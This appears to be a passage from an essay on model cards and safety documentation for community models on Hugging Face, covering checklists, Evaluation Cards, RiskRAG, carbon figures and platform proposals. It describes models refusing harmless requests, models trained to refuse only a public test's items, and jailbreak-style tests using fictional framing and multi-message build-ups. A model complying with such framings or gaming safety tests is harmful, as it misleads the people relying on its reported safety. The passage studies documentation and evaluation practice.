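Chae and colleagues acknowledge research showing that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, can burden businesses and crowd out more useful information. They reply that people who build on models are more technically capable than ordinary consumers. This reply is weak, because almost half of the analysts in Crisan and colleagues' study read a model's card and still could not say what the model did. A much shorter card listing the base model, the training data and a few test results would suit small uploaders better.

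Another objection is that developers report on themselves. Chae and colleagues argue that selective reporting is harder to sustain when the card, the use policy and the licence have to agree. But a developer can write three consistent documents that are all misleading. Chae and colleagues also suggest outside audits and checks by the platform, which address the problem more directly.

They also propose a revised version of Apache 2.0, the most common licence in their sample. Anyone who passed on a modified model would have to state prominently in its card that they changed it. This would give the original developer grounds for a legal complaint against anyone who left out the notice. However, it is unsettled whether copyright covers model weights, and developers have few practical ways to find violations.

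### Tick boxes and long checklists

One box in the template reads "Refuses suicide method requests". A developer could tick it after trying one request or a thousand. An empty box could mean that the model failed, that nobody tested it, or that the uploader skipped the page.

Another item in the same template, on system prompt leaks, avoids part of this problem. Its choices are "Resistant", "Vulnerable" and "Not tested", so a reader can tell a bad result from a missing one.

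Tick boxes take seconds to complete, software can compare them across thousands of models, and a false tick is easier to challenge than a vague paragraph. They work best for simple facts about what the uploader did, such as whether anyone tested safety after fine-tuning. They are much less useful for describing how a model behaves, which is usually a matter of degree.

A longer checklist would not solve this. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) drew 43 ethical requirements from sources including 26 guidelines and ten real model cards. All ten cards covered the quality of the data, training or results. Six had some kind of risk assessment, but none explained how the developer protected the model from outside threats.

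The list is useful for reminding developers of subjects they forget. Using it as a form would encourage essay-length answers, because many of the items are requests for developers to "explain" their measures. A company could write one explanation and reuse it for every model it released. Puhlfürß and colleagues themselves note that a simpler framework is easier for practitioners to accept but may leave out important details.

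### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and requires almost nothing from the uploader. It describes a system that collects published test results and displays them with information about the tests. The system covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

The system traces each score to the exact test behind it. A claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, for instance, leads to one part of a benchmark called MATH-500. Readers then get four kinds of information:

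| Signal | What a reader learns |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the tester published the basic settings needed to repeat the test |
| Completeness | How much of a 28-field description of the benchmark is available |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the score |
| Comparability | Whether scores from different testers or settings differ by more than 5 percent |

Missing information is easy to see. If nobody has documented how the tester prompted the model, the default view includes a plain sentence saying so. Researchers can switch to a view that lists each missing setting.

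Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5 percent of results were missing at least one basic setting, usually the limit on answer length or the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. For 180 pairings of a model with a benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders had supplied an average of 16.6 percent of the basic settings, while the developers had supplied none.

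Independent checks were also rare, since only one party had reported results for 98.2 percent of the pairs. Several organizations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of those their scores differed by more than the 5 percent threshold. Another tester might therefore not get the score that a card reports.

The system's main weakness for community models is that it depends on published results. It covers about one model for every 500 that Hugging Face hosts, and large, well-known models are overrepresented. If nobody has published test results for a hobbyist's model, the system has nothing to collect. Reuel and colleagues accept this limit because people have seldom adopted forms that they must complete by hand.

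Readers could also mistake completeness for safety. The completeness score measures how well people have documented a benchmark, and the median was 10.7 percent. A model that complied with every harmful request could appear beside a perfect score if the benchmark was fully documented. Reuel and colleagues assign no grades or rankings, which reduces this risk. Another website could still rank the scores, and developers would then have a reason to fill in fields just to raise them.

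### Risk text from similar models

Software can also write the risk section. RiskRAG, the tool whose reports most developers preferred to ordinary risk sections in one trial, works as follows:

1. It compares a description of the new model with 2,672 model cards and 649 recorded incidents, and selects the most similar.
2. GPT-4o extracts risks from them and rewrites each one in a standard form, starting with a verb.
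3. Another tool suggests likely uses of the model, and RiskRAG matches the risks to them.
4. Risks rank higher if they apply to more uses or have already caused a real incident.

The software never runs the new model. In one example from Rao and colleagues, people reportedly used Meta's Llama to make chatbots that acted out violent scenes. RiskRAG linked this incident to versions of Llama and to similar models such as Falcon-7B and Phi-2. Falcon-7B and Phi-2 may carry the same risk, but the incident is not evidence of how either responds.

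The tool can distinguish between some models of the same type. If an image generator's description mentions training on explicit pictures, its report can include risks that would not appear for a model trained on safe pictures. This works only if the uploader has described the model, and a card that lists the training data as "None" gives the tool very little to search with.

Generated text also hides the most useful warning an empty card gives, that nobody has considered the risks, because a fluent list of risks and precautions looks like the work of someone who has. If many uploaders published such lists, later versions of the tool would draw on software-written text, and the same risks could spread from card to card without anyone checking them.

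Rao and colleagues describe RiskRAG as an aid for developers, not a definitive solution. It could especially help uploaders identify misuse risks, because it draws on incidents that most of them never consider. Hugging Face could show uploaders the output as a list of things to test, then publish only their test results. If it also published the list, it could label it as generated and keep it separate from the uploader's measurements.

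### What carbon reporting shows about automatic fields

Carbon emissions are the best example of a field that is filled in automatically on Hugging Face. The metadata can hold the emissions in grams, the source of the figure, the type of training and the location, according to *The Hidden AI Race* (2025). AutoTrain, a Hugging Face tool that trains models for users, added the emissions figure itself.

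AutoTrain and its predecessor AutoNLP produced 84.8 percent of the environmental sections in Liang and colleagues' audit. A search for copied text would class the standard wording of these sections as boilerplate, but the grams of CO2 they report could differ for every model. An audit that discards standard phrases therefore needs to keep the values reported with them.

The field spread only as far as the tools did:

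| Date | Models | Models with emissions information | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 74,970 | 639 | 0.85% |
| March 2023 | 170,464 | 1,417 | 0.83% |
| About August 2025 | 2,099,013 | 2,422 | 0.12% |

The first row counts sections of text and the others count the metadata field, but the fall after 2023 is too large for that difference to explain. *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models* (Castaño, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues, 2023) found that about 1,293 of the 1,417 models came from AutoTrain. Few other uploaders filled in the field, so the share probably dropped as people uploaded more models made with other tools.

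Many of the AutoTrain models had no other documentation, so a precise emissions figure did not mean that anyone had written the rest of the card. Castaño and colleagues suspected that many of these models were low quality.

Numbers can also be wrong. In *Hugging Carbon*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026) started with 338 popular models that had published emissions. They rejected 46 of the figures, 33 for clear errors such as wrong units and 13 for implausible values.

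Training one text-moderation model supposedly produced 0.04 grams of carbon dioxide. At a typical 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, that is 0.0001 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a 400-watt processor for about a second, which is too short for any real training run. At the other extreme, the figure for Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason1-7B was 5,380 tonnes, nearly ten times the estimate for GPT-3, although GPT-3's training took almost a hundred times as many operations.

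Wang and colleagues could catch these errors because emissions depend on energy use, which they could estimate from other facts. They could not have checked a sentence about caring for the environment this way. The Cosmos figure is no longer on Nvidia's own page, but a copy of the model in another account still had it. Corrections to numbers, like corrections to text, can fail to reach copies.

A safety score is harder to check because no simple calculation links it to a model's size or training. Someone has to repeat the test with the same requests and settings, so an automatic safety field would need to store those as well as the score.

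### One card written two ways

Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes an invented chatbot, Alder-8B-Instruct, on gardening questions. The new model, Alder-8B-Garden, goes online with this risk section:

> This model may reflect biases in its training data and can give wrong or unsafe answers. We recommend human oversight in sensitive settings. Use it at your own risk.

Every sentence would suit a model that writes poetry or translates contracts. Here is a second version of the same section:

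> We fine-tuned Alder-8B-Instruct on 12,000 gardening answers. Another model, Birch-70B, wrote about a quarter of them. In July 2026 we gave the original and fine-tuned models the same requests with no system prompt, and two people judged the answers. The requests, settings and answers are in the `tests` folder.

| Result | Alder-8B-Instruct | Alder-8B-Garden |
|---|---|---|
| Complied with a direct harmful request | 11 of 200 | 38 of 200 |
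| Complied with the same request framed as fiction | 34 of 200 | 97 of 200 |
| Complied after a five-message build-up | 9 of 50 | 21 of 50 |
| Refused a harmless request | 14 of 200 | 6 of 200 |
| Called a poisonous plant safe to eat | 7 of 120 | 10 of 120 |
| Complied with a harmful request in Spanish | Not tested | Not tested |

The second row would probably matter most to a company planning a gardening app for schools. Fine-tuning raised compliance with fictional requests from 17 to nearly 49 percent, so the company would need a filter or a different model. The fourth row shows an improvement, because the new model refuses fewer harmless questions.

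In the plant row, the difference between 7 and 10 mistakes could easily be chance, so it is not good evidence that fine-tuning made the model worse. But a model that gets one in 12 of these questions wrong is unsuitable for foragers, however its base model performs. A general safety benchmark would probably not include such questions. This is the main objection to relying on standard tests, and the answer is to leave room for at least one row that reflects the model's intended use.

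The table is hard to copy onto another model's card without lying, and Spanish speakers can see from the last row that they have no results to rely on. But the hobbyist could have made up the numbers, and others would find out only if someone used the test files to rerun the tests.

The five completed rows require 1,540 answers from the two models. At ten seconds per answer, each judge would need more than four hours to read them. A language model could judge them faster but would make its own mistakes. Few hobbyists are likely to do either kind of judging for a model they are giving away.

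### Why a developer might not publish a bad result

On November 16, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. The card has sections on performance across demographic groups and on known limitations. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organization that holds material from past cases.

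*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main detection signal caught about 61.3 percent of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for other racial groups. An overall score would have hidden this difference. Margaret Mitchell, who led the 2018 proposal for model cards, co-wrote the commentary.

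An organization that uses the classifier can act on these figures, for instance by changing the score at which it sends an image to a person for review. But it can't easily check them. Possessing such images is a crime in most places, so few outsiders could repeat the test.

Rodriguez and colleagues say that fear of criticism or legal liability discourages companies from publishing such results. OpenAI's competitors in this field have not published model cards, so nobody can tell whether their classifiers are better or worse. For now, critics can quote an embarrassing number only for OpenAI. Developers would have less to fear from a bad result if the card for every comparable model included the same row.

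### What Hugging Face could do without a law

As a first step, when an uploader fills in the `base_model` field, Hugging Face could show the base model's card on the new page and label every safety result on it as the original model's. The uploader's own text would appear separately. Uploaders would have no reason to copy warnings, and a correction to the original card would appear on every page that shows it. Chae and colleagues suggest similar software to pass information about a model's origin from one release to the next, with digitally signed cards.

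Readers might skip the label and assume that the base model's good results still apply. The page could reduce this risk by putting "Not tested since fine-tuning" above the old results. The base-model field may also be wrong, as it may have been for some of the models that Han and Takahashi tested. Hugging Face could compare a new model's weights with those of the base model the uploader named, and ask the uploader about any large difference.

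Hugging Face could go further with a standard test that runs the same requests on a fine-tuned model and its base, then use the results to fill in the first four rows of a table like the one for Alder-8B-Garden. A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about three times as many operations per token as running it. If each answer is about as long as each training example, producing all 1,540 answers would take about 4 percent of the computation used for one pass through the 12,000 gardening examples. Judging the answers would add to that.

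Testing every upload would still be expensive, so Hugging Face could limit testing to models that reach 100 downloads. Erfan and colleagues counted about 98,000 of these.

Some uploaders would try to beat the test. If the requests were public, they could train a model to refuse exactly those. Hugging Face could keep some requests secret and replace them regularly, but outsiders would then find it harder to check the results. A model could also score well by refusing almost everything, so the test would also have to include harmless requests.

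Chae and colleagues also suggest rewarding good documentation with badges or a higher place in search results. If Hugging Face based these rewards on completed sections, uploaders could get them with generated text. It would do better to reward test results that others could repeat, and to give bad results as much credit as good ones, because otherwise uploaders would publish only the tests their models passed.

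A model with its refusals removed could have excellent documentation, including an accurately reported, very low refusal rate, and rewarding that documentation with a higher search position would help more people find the model. Hugging Face could exclude such models from the scheme while still showing their results.

Competitors might also distrust the rankings. Nvidia, which has agreed to buy Hugging Face, publishes its own models there and would have a stake in how they ranked. Publishing the ranking formula and the test results would let others check for favouritism.

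Another proposal would require people to acknowledge a safety notice before downloading a model. This would have little effect on companies whose software downloads models automatically, and many other users would probably click through without reading. Chae and colleagues leave open whether any of their measures would reduce misuse, and propose comparing misuse rates between models with more and less detailed documentation.

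Hugging Face is also better placed than most users to penalize false results. It could retest a random sample of models each month and mark any published figure that was far off, after allowing for ordinary variation between runs. An uploader who had invented the numbers would lose the badge, and the correction would appear on the model's page, where people decide whether to download it.
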